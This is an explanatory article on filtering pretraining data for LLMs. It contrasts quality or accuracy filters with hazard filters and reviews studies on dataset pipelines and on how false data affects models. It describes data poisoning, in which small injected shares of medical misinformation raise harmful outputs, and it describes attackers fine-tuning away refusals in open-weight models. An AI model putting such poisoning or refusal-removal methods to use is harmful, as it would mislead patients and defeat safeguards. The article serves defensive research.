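# Filtering False Data and Filtering True but Hazardous Knowledge from AI Training Data

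## What separates a false document from a hazardous one?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Developers train it on documents, most of them web pages. As the model predicts each token in a document, an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also known as weights) to make the correct token slightly more likely. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses trillions of tokens. Before it begins, developers discard much of the text they have collected, some because it is wrong or worthless and some because it is accurate and could help a person cause mass harm.

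Removing false documents and removing hazardous ones are both called data filtering, and descriptions of training tend not to distinguish them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, says filtering is meant "to improve data quality and reduce unwanted content", and lists unsafe and adult sites alongside low-quality and boilerplate ones as typical removals.

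### How documents become knowledge

A language model learns facts because they help it predict text, and it learns them gradually. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to pretraining data and tracked whether the model learned them. Its knowledge of a fact built up through many tiny updates and decayed unless the fact appeared again. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it.

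Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this using invented facts, which the models could not have learned elsewhere. One was that a spice named Arqous comes from celery stalks. They generated a few hundred short documents that mention each fact in passing, mixed these into the pretraining text at controlled rates, and then tested the models with four-choice questions. In small models with 360 million parameters, accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In English, it rose from 34%, not far above chance, to 96%.

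Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove later. This is the main argument for filtering the text before pretraining.

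Attackers can fine-tune a model too if they have its parameters, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall an open one. A downloaded model also runs without its developer's monitoring, and its new owner can train away its refusals. A model's tamper resistance is how much retraining it takes to restore an ability that the developer removed.

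### What a filter does

A filter scores each document and uses a threshold to decide which ones to drop. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, write the score as a function $v(x)$ that assigns a number to each document $x$. For example, $v(x)$ might be the estimated probability that $x$ is a Wikipedia article, and the filter might keep $x$ only if $v(x) > 0.9$. This procedure does not determine what the score should measure.

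A quality filter scores documents by how much they should improve the model's performance. The score can simply measure how closely a document resembles Wikipedia, and the filter rarely checks whether anything in the document is true. An accuracy filter would judge the document's claims. A hazard filter removes documents because the knowledge in them, if true, could help someone cause serious harm. Several teams have built and tested hazard filters, including O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*. The survey by Albalak and colleagues lists five common objectives of data selection: better performance, less training data, more efficient selection, uncontaminated tests, and less bias and toxicity. The list doesn't include checking for truth or withholding dangerous knowledge.

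Quality filtering also removes by far the most text of these operations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that one standard pipeline, which also removes duplicates, keeps 2.1% of its original pool of web text.

A filter's recall is the share of the documents deserving removal that it removed, and its precision is the share of the removed documents that deserved it. A stricter threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, so developers have to decide whether it is worse to miss documents that should go or to remove documents that should stay. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

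### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could either do harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". The field still uses this definition, which covers only true information. Bostrom explicitly sets aside the harm that false information does, such as persuading people that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because he considers many of the ways it does harm obvious.

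Bostrom gives the example of a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will return home. The information is accurate and the family needs it, but it becomes dangerous when a burglar has it too. Bostrom also distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a suitably prepared person to work out the rest. A filter that catches every blueprint may therefore still leave the idea in many newspaper articles.

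Truth and danger are thus separate properties, and a claim can have either without the other.

| | Hazardous or harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **True** | Where a family keeps its cash, and when the house is empty | Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain |
| **False** | Drinking alcohol protects against COVID-19 | Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks |

An ideal accuracy filter would remove everything in the bottom row, including the spice example, while an ideal hazard filter would remove only what is in the top left cell.

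Harmful false documents and hazardous true ones differ in who gets hurt. A false cure hurts the person who believes it. *Double trouble* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues, 2020) describes an outbreak in Iran of poisoning by methanol, a toxic alcohol, which false claims that alcohol protects against COVID-19 seem to have triggered. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* reports cases in every Iranian province and deaths in 26 of 31, though it attributes the poisonings more to a shortage of disinfectant and to sellers who passed methanol off as ethanol.

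The person misled by a false weapons recipe is the attacker, who usually fails as a result. The Global Observatory's *MI6 Helps al-Qaeda Hold a Bake Sale* (2011) recounts how British intelligence replaced weapons instructions in an online extremist magazine with garbled code from a page of cupcake recipes. Readers of that version learned nothing they could use, though the publishers reissued the magazine two weeks later. A recipe with one mistake may still help an expert who can spot it. But as a rule, the more wrong a weapons document is, the lower a priority it is for a hazard filter and the higher a priority it should be for an accuracy filter.

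A lot of text fits none of the table's four cells. A restaurant review, for example, is an opinion. A 1970 textbook that blames stomach ulcers on stress reflected accepted medicine at the time, and it is still an accurate record of what doctors then believed. Fiction doesn't claim to be true, but developers may still have reasons to remove some of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats removing stories about misbehaving AI as a separate project from removing dangerous capabilities. Such stories contain no hazardous facts, but the worry is that a model trained on them will learn to act like their characters. This is a concern about propensity (a tendency to behave in a certain way), which the table doesn't cover. The table also sorts individual claims, while most filters remove whole documents, and a single page can contain claims from all four cells.

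### Two goals

The difference between the two tasks is easiest to see when each is written as a choice. Let $D$ be all the documents collected, $S$ the part that the developer keeps, and $M_S$ the model that results from training on $S$. A filter against falsehood should make the model's average error on ordinary questions $q$ as small as possible:

$$\min_{S \subseteq D} \; \operatorname*{average}_{q} \; \text{error}(M_S, q)$$

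Published formulas for data selection look much like this. *Meta-rater* (2025), for instance, defines the task as choosing the subset that minimises the model's loss on a validation set. Loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, so if that text repeats a popular mistake, the model scores better by repeating it too. The formula above therefore needs answers that somebody has checked.

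A hazard filter has a different target. It should make the most that a determined attacker can get out of the model as small as possible, while the model's useful abilities stay above some floor $u$:

$$\min_{S \subseteq D} \; \max_{a \in A} \; \text{gain}(M_S, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{usefulness}(M_S) \geq u$$

Here $A$ is the set of things the attacker can do, from clever prompting to fine-tuning, and $\text{gain}$ is how much dangerous help the attacker gets by doing $a$. The formula takes the maximum because an attacker, unlike an ordinary user, tries one method after another and keeps whichever works. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that worst-case assessment of these models must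 cover malicious fine-tuning.

The result then depends on $A$. If the attacker has unlimited resources, the formula is useless. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so every choice of $S$ would come out equally bad. A sensible $A$ therefore limits the attacker's resources. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes an adversary who could not train a comparable model from scratch but can do substantial additional training on a finished one. A claim that a hazard filter "works" means little unless it specifies the resources available to the attacker.

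The floor on retained knowledge matters just as much, because without it the best hazard filter would be one that deletes everything. Falsehood filtering doesn't need a floor, because if a developer removes all of chemistry to get rid of some false chemistry, the model gets chemistry questions wrong and its average error rises. Hazard filtering has no such built-in penalty, so its designers must specify both the knowledge they want removed (the target domain) and the knowledge they want left intact (the retained domain).

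Researchers often use a less strict version of this goal. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a project at the AI developer Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aim for the largest possible drop on tests of harmful capability with the smallest possible drop on tests of harmless capability. This goal favors preserving harmless capability but sets no minimum for it. It also doesn't account for an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and they leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

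### A million documents

Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 1,000 are false and another 1,000 are hazardous. An accuracy filter catches 90% of the false ones, and a hazard filter catches 90% of the hazardous ones. By that measure, the two filters perform equally well.

Mistaken removals can do more harm in a hazard filter than in an accuracy filter. Suppose each filter correctly removes 900 documents but also removes 1% of the 999,000 it should have kept. Each then loses 9,990 good documents, for a precision of about 8%. If the accuracy filter's mistakes are spread evenly across subjects, the loss barely matters, because 99% of the good text on every subject remains. The hazard filter's mistakes are likely to be concentrated in the sciences closest to its target, where 9,990 documents could be a large part of what the model would have read.

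The effect of the 100 leftover documents of each kind matters more. Suppose each false one contains a different mistake, on a subject that 20 other documents get right. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would repeat each mistake about one time in 21. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would never repeat the mistake, because the correct answer would be more common. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* offers some indirect support, since it found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, though low quality and falsehood are different things.

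Outvoting can fail, most obviously when all 100 documents repeat the same mistake and few others cover the subject. The form of the error also matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on math problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. Under its scoring, a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct answer a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. In larger models, wrong answers that followed a learnable rule lowered the correct share from 55% to 43%.

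The 100 hazardous documents are true, so the rest of the corpus should not contradict them, and whether the model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears. If the documents contain 100 different facts, once each, the measurements by Gaber and colleagues suggest that a small model would learn almost nothing. If all 100 state the same fact, the model would probably learn much more. A logarithmic curve drawn from 34% accuracy at no exposures to 96% at 1,000 gives roughly 75% at 100. By this rough estimate, a filter that removed 90% of 1,000 such documents would leave about two-thirds of the learning in place.

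This estimate is based on small models and very short documents that each state one simple fact. A dangerous ability requires many facts and the skill to combine them, so it should be harder to learn from fragments. But larger models may need fewer repetitions, and Casper and colleagues list whether they require more extensive filtering as an open question. An attacker can also train the model further to build on what it learned from the fragments.

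False documents that get past the filter should therefore mostly have little effect on the model, while hazardous ones that get past it should mostly remain dangerous. Experiments could contradict either half of this prediction. The first half fails if one false document in ten thousand makes a model noticeably worse on ordinary questions. The second fails if a model trained on those 100 hazardous documents gives a determined attacker no more help than a model trained on none of them.

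## Do quality filters remove false statements?

The accuracy filter in that example is hypothetical. Developers instead run quality filters on web text, which remove some false text because some false pages are also spam or gibberish. But fluent false text seems about as likely to pass these filters as fluent true text.

FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, is a good example because its makers published their filtering thresholds. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and tested the processing steps by training small models on the resulting data. Suppose one page in the archive is a well-written English article claiming that alcohol protects against COVID-19.

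### From web page to training text

The pipeline first extracts the text from each page's code and drops any site on a blocklist. The blocklist is the only step that considers who published a page. It could include unreliable publishers, but FineWeb's covers only adult content. A small classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline keeps pages that score at least 0.65. This step keeps the alcohol article but would drop an accurate medical article in Polish.

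The next step removes duplicates. A program cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and boils these down to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. For any two documents, the chance that a given number matches is $s$, the share of all their five-word sequences that appear in both. If all eight numbers match in at least one group, the program treats the documents as duplicates and keeps only one. The probability of that is

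$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

which comes to about 77% when $s = 0.75$ but only 5% when $s = 0.5$. So if fifty sites copy the alcohol article word for word, one copy survives, but if fifty sites retell it in their own words, most or all of them survive. Truth plays no part in this. The step still matters for truth, though, because it changes how often the model encounters each claim.

Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once. In one old snapshot, a model trained on the tenth of the text they kept performed worse than one trained on the nine-tenths they removed, and the kept text contained more advertising and keyword lists. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so an article that stays online for years can appear in the dataset dozens of times.

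The next filters are simple rules about the shape of the text. FineWeb drops a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters sit in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues picked these rules from more than 50 candidate statistics by checking which ones improved benchmark scores. Together the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The alcohol article passes again because it consists of ordinary paragraphs, but an accurate table of boiling points might be dropped.

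### The classifier

The last step is a trained classifier, and pipelines differ most in how they build it. FineWeb-Edu is a stricter version of FineWeb that keeps 1.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. To build it, Penedo and colleagues used the language model Llama-3-70B to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, ran it on the whole dataset, and kept the pages whose predicted score rounded to 3 or more.

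The scoring instructions give points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and detailed reasoning, but they don't mention correctness or call for any checking. Llama may still have given low scores to some obvious nonsense, since a page had to be "appropriate for educational use" to earn a third point. The filter raised a small test model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also concentrates academic text, which matters for filtering hazardous knowledge.

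In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish a reference set from random web pages. Their dataset, DCLM, contains the 10% of pages that most resemble the reference set, which combines synthetic instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Models trained on pages selected with this reference set averaged 41.0 across 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when the reference set was Wikipedia. The closest thing to a measure of reputation in the study was PageRank, which ranks a page by the links that lead to it. In a separate comparison with smaller models, keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1.

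In both cases, the option that sounds more trustworthy performed worse. Li and colleagues were measuring benchmark performance, so this doesn't show that the better-performing data contained more errors. It does show that benchmark scores decide the choice of reference set, so this procedure will select a less reliable set if it gives better scores.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset combines both kinds of classifier. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) scored every document with two educational classifiers and the DCLM classifier, and took the highest of the three scores. They sorted the documents into 20 buckets by score and trained a partly finished model further on each bucket. They then assigned the final quality labels according to how well the model did on nine tasks, so "high quality" in Nemotron-CC means text that raised benchmark scores.

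Su and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the low-quality documents in the style of Wikipedia, to reduce "noise and errors". They say they use the model to change the style of the text they supply, not as a source of knowledge. Rewriting can fix a garbled sentence, but if it works as intended, the alcohol article would still make the same claim, only in the style of an encyclopedia.

### The test on news articles

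The most direct test of whether a quality filter responds to truth comes from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter is a classifier that uses the words and short phrases in a document to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web text. They applied it to about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. A filter that tracked factual reliability should have scored the reliable outlets higher.

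The distributions of quality scores for articles from reliable and unreliable outlets did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). The sample was large enough that this p-value implies the two distributions almost coincide. Whatever threshold a developer picked, the share of articles passing it would differ between the two groups by only about two percentage points.

One weakness of the test is that it uses ratings of outlets rather than individual articles. Unreliable outlets also publish accurate information, such as football results, which would shrink any gap. Still, a filter that was fairly sensitive to truth should have produced a visible gap.

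Another test by Gururangan and colleagues suggests why it didn't. They ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam and found only a weak correlation (0.12) between its scores and the examiners' grades. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. The scores depended mainly on subject and tone, and a dubious political site has much the same subjects and tone as a newspaper.

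Nobody appears to have published the same test for the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or Nemotron-CC. Later researchers have studied other questions, such as how much the scores depend on style.

### Same content, better style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to change only style and formatting, without adding or removing facts. They scored both versions of each document with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two educational classifiers from Nemotron-CC, each named after the language model that supplied its training scores.

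| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly passed at threshold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The average score rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined, but the overall rise was modest, and most documents stayed on the same side of the threshold. Some scores moved much more than the average. A customer's review of a cup of chocolate tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to 3, a pass under FineWeb-Edu's rules.

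The rubric partly explains this, since it explicitly rewards coherence and a clear style. But the language model behind the scores also gave higher ratings than people did. When three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the model's. These were the documents whose classifier scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary web pages could well be smaller.

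In the experiment, the scores rose while the facts stayed roughly fixed, though it didn't separate true documents from false ones. Someone who wants a false article to survive the filter can therefore improve its chances at almost no cost by having a language model tidy it up.

### Why the filters work anyway

These classifiers reliably improve models, even if they respond mostly to style and subject. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual explanation for this improvement, that the classifiers find web pages similar to an excellent reference set, is at best partly correct.

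Their argument starts from what such a classifier computes. If it is as good as it can be, and trained on equal numbers of reference and web documents, its score for a document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio between the two. Suppose that one kind of document makes up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The common kind scores 0.67 and the rare kind 0.91, even though the common kind is more typical of the reference set. A document gets a high score largely by being unlike the rest of the web.

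Strict filtering should therefore make a model worse at predicting parts of the reference set, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that it did. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose, but for most reference sets, the model's loss on that set fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. When they divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score, the loss kept falling on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the ARC questions, which explains why accuracy on those questions rose.

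A model trained on filtered data can outperform one trained on the filter's own reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then filtered the web again using that set as the reference, and a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad data at scale.

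Here, "bad" text means only text that lowers the score because it is common on the web and rare in the reference set, such as keyword spam and broken formatting. A false claim lowers a page's score only if it comes with wording of that kind, and the alcohol article has none.

### A rubric that includes accuracy

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) did include truth in its scoring instructions. The paper describes a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria. To build the filter, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality on six criteria. The first, "Content Accuracy", covers factual correctness, credible sources and the absence of misinformation. The others are clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness.

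This is still far from an accuracy filter. Llama gave each document one overall label, so a false but well-written article could make up for its inaccuracy by doing well on the other five criteria. Llama also couldn't look anything up, and would have tended to pass popular mistakes it had learned in its own training. The small classifier trained on these labels then processed at most the first 512 tokens of each document, roughly a page. It matched Llama's labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 75%, but since the labels mix six criteria, this figure doesn't measure how well it detects errors.

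Another language model rated the finished models' writing highly, but the models scored poorly on benchmarks. Godey and colleagues had expected some shortfall because they avoided selecting for educational content, but its size surprised them. Neither result isolates the effect of the accuracy criterion.

To understand the benchmark gap, the researchers hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked everything with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, while GAPERON's did not particularly favor them. If test questions have leaked onto the web, a developer who keeps only the top 5% of pages by DCLM score makes them about 20 times as common in the training data as in the unfiltered pages.

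It is unclear how much leaked questions inflate benchmark scores. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model trained partly on DCLM, compared with 1% for its predecessor. But in earlier work, Li and colleagues deleted the overlaps they could detect between DCLM and two benchmarks, and their model then did slightly better (52.7% on MMLU, up from 51.8%). Even without leaks, a filter that favors exam-style text can raise exam scores without removing any false statements.

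### What an accuracy filter would need

Outright errors may be fairly rare in training data. *Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 work on models that learn from text they generate, describes a test in which a language model checked 10,000 real training documents. The model found factual errors in 1.81% of them and none in 66.74%, and judged factuality to be undefined for the remaining 31.44%. The true error rate could be higher, since the model would miss errors it would make itself. In two sets of synthetic documents written by language models, the measured error rates were 8.65% and 15.09%.

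With errors this rare, even a checker that seldom makes mistakes would have low precision, as in the million-document example. A filter that keeps only verified documents would also discard the third of the corpus that is neither true nor false.

An accuracy filter would first have to split each document into checkable claims, because deleting a long article over one wrong date would be wasteful. It would also have to distinguish asserting a claim from mentioning it, since a page that debunks the alcohol rumor has to state the rumor. The closest published method is in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which describes a pipeline that removes incorrect claims from documents and merges the rest into new text for fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

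The filter would then need something to check the claims against. Ratings of publishers are easy to apply but cover little of the web. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) describes a dataset of 1.4 million news articles labeled using expert ratings of 579 websites. Each article inherits its site's rating, and the dividing line between low and high quality is the median, so a site that scores 0.82 out of 1 counts as low quality. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-experts overestimated the credibility of mainstream news media.

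Checking individual claims would be more precise than quality filtering but would take much more computation. By a common approximation, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes two. A checker as large as the model being trained would therefore add about a third to the training computation just by processing every document once, before it looked anything up. By comparison, FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which has about 110 million parameters, processed 15 trillion tokens' worth of documents in 6,000 GPU hours. A rich developer could afford a large checker, particularly if several models shared the cleaned data, but it would cost far more than anyone spends on a quality filter.

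Someone would also have to decide what to do when credible sources disagree, or when a claim was right at the time of writing. The 1970 textbook on stomach ulcers fails a check against current medicine, even though it matches the medicine of its time. A filter that runs once, before pretraining, can be no more current than its sources. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one-time data curation struggles as facts change, and recommends also updating models after training.

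There appears to be no published accuracy filter of this kind at pretraining scale. Penedo and colleagues point out that developers often treat their data curation as a trade secret, so a private one could exist. But developers may see little reason to pay for one if large models tolerate unfiltered text as well as recent experiments suggest.

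## What does false training data do to a model?

A developer who trains without an accuracy filter relies on correct text to outweigh the errors. This is riskier when the errors are consistent with one another, or when the false text appears in fine-tuning, after the model has trained on nearly all its other data.

### Scattered and consistent errors

Data compression is the basis for one explanation of why scattered errors should matter less. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because a token it gives probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits to record. Training a model to predict its documents therefore also trains it to compress them.

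A training set might contain thousands of algebra problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The rules of algebra reproduce all the correct solutions. If the incorrect ones come from random errors, the model has to memorize them one by one, which takes far more capacity. But if they all come from one misconception, such as never flipping the sign when a term crosses the equals sign, a single short rule reproduces them too, and compression no longer favors the correct solutions.

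In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov tested this account by training models from scratch on math problems that each appear with a correct and a wrong solution. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others one false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

The usual way to score such a model is to take the correct solution and one wrong solution and see which the model finds more probable. This flatters the model. Say a problem has 12 possible wrong answers. A model that only copies frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer, but it can't tell which error is coming, so it gives about 4% to each wrong one. The correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore counted every wrong answer that the error generator could produce. If the correct answer has probability $c$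 and the wrong ones have probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the correct answer's share is

$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The two measures give very different results for the same models.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Random errors: correct share | Consistent errors: correct share |
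| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Judged by pairs, even the smallest model seems strongly drawn to the truth. Judged by share, only the largest is, and only modestly. The low shares of the small models don't mean that they preferred errors, because they waste probability on answers that never occurred in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen only correct solutions still gave them just 64%. Against consistent errors, the correct answer never got more than half of the probability. (The slight shortfall arises because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings are more probable.)

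The type of error also affected the models' own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 53% of test problems, and models trained with consistent errors solved 36%.

These results fit the compression account, but two experiments meant to confirm it failed to do so. The account predicts that a false rule should lose more probability if it takes more room to store. Krestnikov varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, and in the largest model the correct answer's share of the probability fell slightly, from 56% to 51%, when it should have risen. In the other experiment, as the number of false rules in the training set increased to ten, the correct answer went from winning 47% of pairs to winning 90%, but its share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%. An earlier version of the paper used the pair results as its central evidence. Krestnikov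 has withdrawn that claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

The correct share changed with whether the model could predict the false answer from the problem. Even when a predictable error pulled that share below half, the correct answer remained more probable than the particular wrong answer in the training text. One consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, did lose some probability to the correct answer, and nobody has explained why.

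When errors are consistent, which solution the model favors depends largely on how often each appears in the training data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favored the false solution in 90%. Random errors had to be far more numerous to do similar damage. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still assigned the correct answer a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% it would have assigned by copying the training frequencies.

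Krestnikov also tested ordinary text, replacing each name in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with a fixed substitute, so that France always became Japan. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs favored the original in only 46–49% of pairs. A rumor that circulates in one standard form, like the claim that alcohol protects against COVID-19, is closer to these consistent substitutions than to a random error.

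### How much falsehood it takes

The real web contains both kinds of error in an unknown mixture. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether the web text that filters discard harms models. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, which ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Each model trained on its sample repeatedly until it stopped improving much or the researchers ran out of computing power.

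Using their smallest sample of text, researchers compared models trained on the raw text with models trained on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version.

They then deliberately added documents with their words in shuffled order. These made a small model worse, but after enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with them than without them, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as normal text. A large enough model can learn from shuffled text because related words still appear near each other, such as "France" and "Paris" in a shuffled sentence about the capital of France.

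Developers can't yet rely on this. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl would begin to outperform training on a standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ they cite for the largest training runs. Below that level, they expect filtering to remain important.

The experiments also provide little evidence about false claims, because random letters and shuffled words don't assert anything and Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted held-out text. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such text is rare. To check, they searched Common Crawl for documents matching the keywords of exam questions and had a language model judge whether each document supported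 the right answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, none contradicted it. This check was very brief and covered four academic subjects, and the results could be quite different for health rumors or politics.

An appendix to the paper gives a simple formula for when a filter improves a model's answers. Treat each answer as a vote among similar training documents. Let $p$ be the share of those documents that give the right answer, and let $r$ be the rate at which wrong documents pass the filter, divided by the rate at which right ones do. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

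$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}$$

For medical genetics, $p$ is about 0.92. A filter that removed 90% of wrong documents and no right ones ($r = 0.1$) would raise it to 0.99. On a subject where only 30% of the documents were right, the same filter would raise $p$ from 0.30 to 0.81. A filter that passes right and wrong documents equally often ($r = 1$) leaves $p$ unchanged. The GPT-3 quality filter was close to $r = 1$ for news articles.

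If a model's answer to a question depends on the balance of evidence in its training data, a tiny amount of falsehood could do damage if it were concentrated on that question. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They chose 60 medical topics that, according to TechSpot, appear in about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile, a public training dataset. In altered copies of the dataset, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with convincing medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

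The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of false data that still had an effect. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the group works, reports that replacing 0.001% of the training data with false data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Carew, summarising the study for clinicians, puts the increase in inaccurate responses at about 5% (p = 0.038). This effect is small, has modest statistical support and comes from a single dataset, but the results with larger amounts of false data make it more believable. The altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks.

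Correct text didn't outweigh the false text, even though the false text would make up only a little more than 1% of what the model read about a topic of average size if it all concerned that topic. Most true text on a topic does not contradict any particular falsehood about it, so a false claim competes with far fewer documents than the size of the topic suggests. In the Common Crawl check by Mohri and colleagues, about 30 documents matched the keywords of a typical astronomy question, but only two of them supported the right answer. Nearly all the rest had no bearing on it either way.

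The unchanged benchmark scores also show that a model's average error can fail to reflect the harm from false training data. A model can get worse on a few medical topics while its average barely changes, and patients who ask about those topics are then more likely to get wrong answers.

### Facts and the decisions built on them

Most studies of false training data test the model only on the altered fact, although Alber and colleagues also had clinicians review generated passages blind. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether false facts affect decisions that depend on them. They further trained eight pretrained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models on the same number of true statements.

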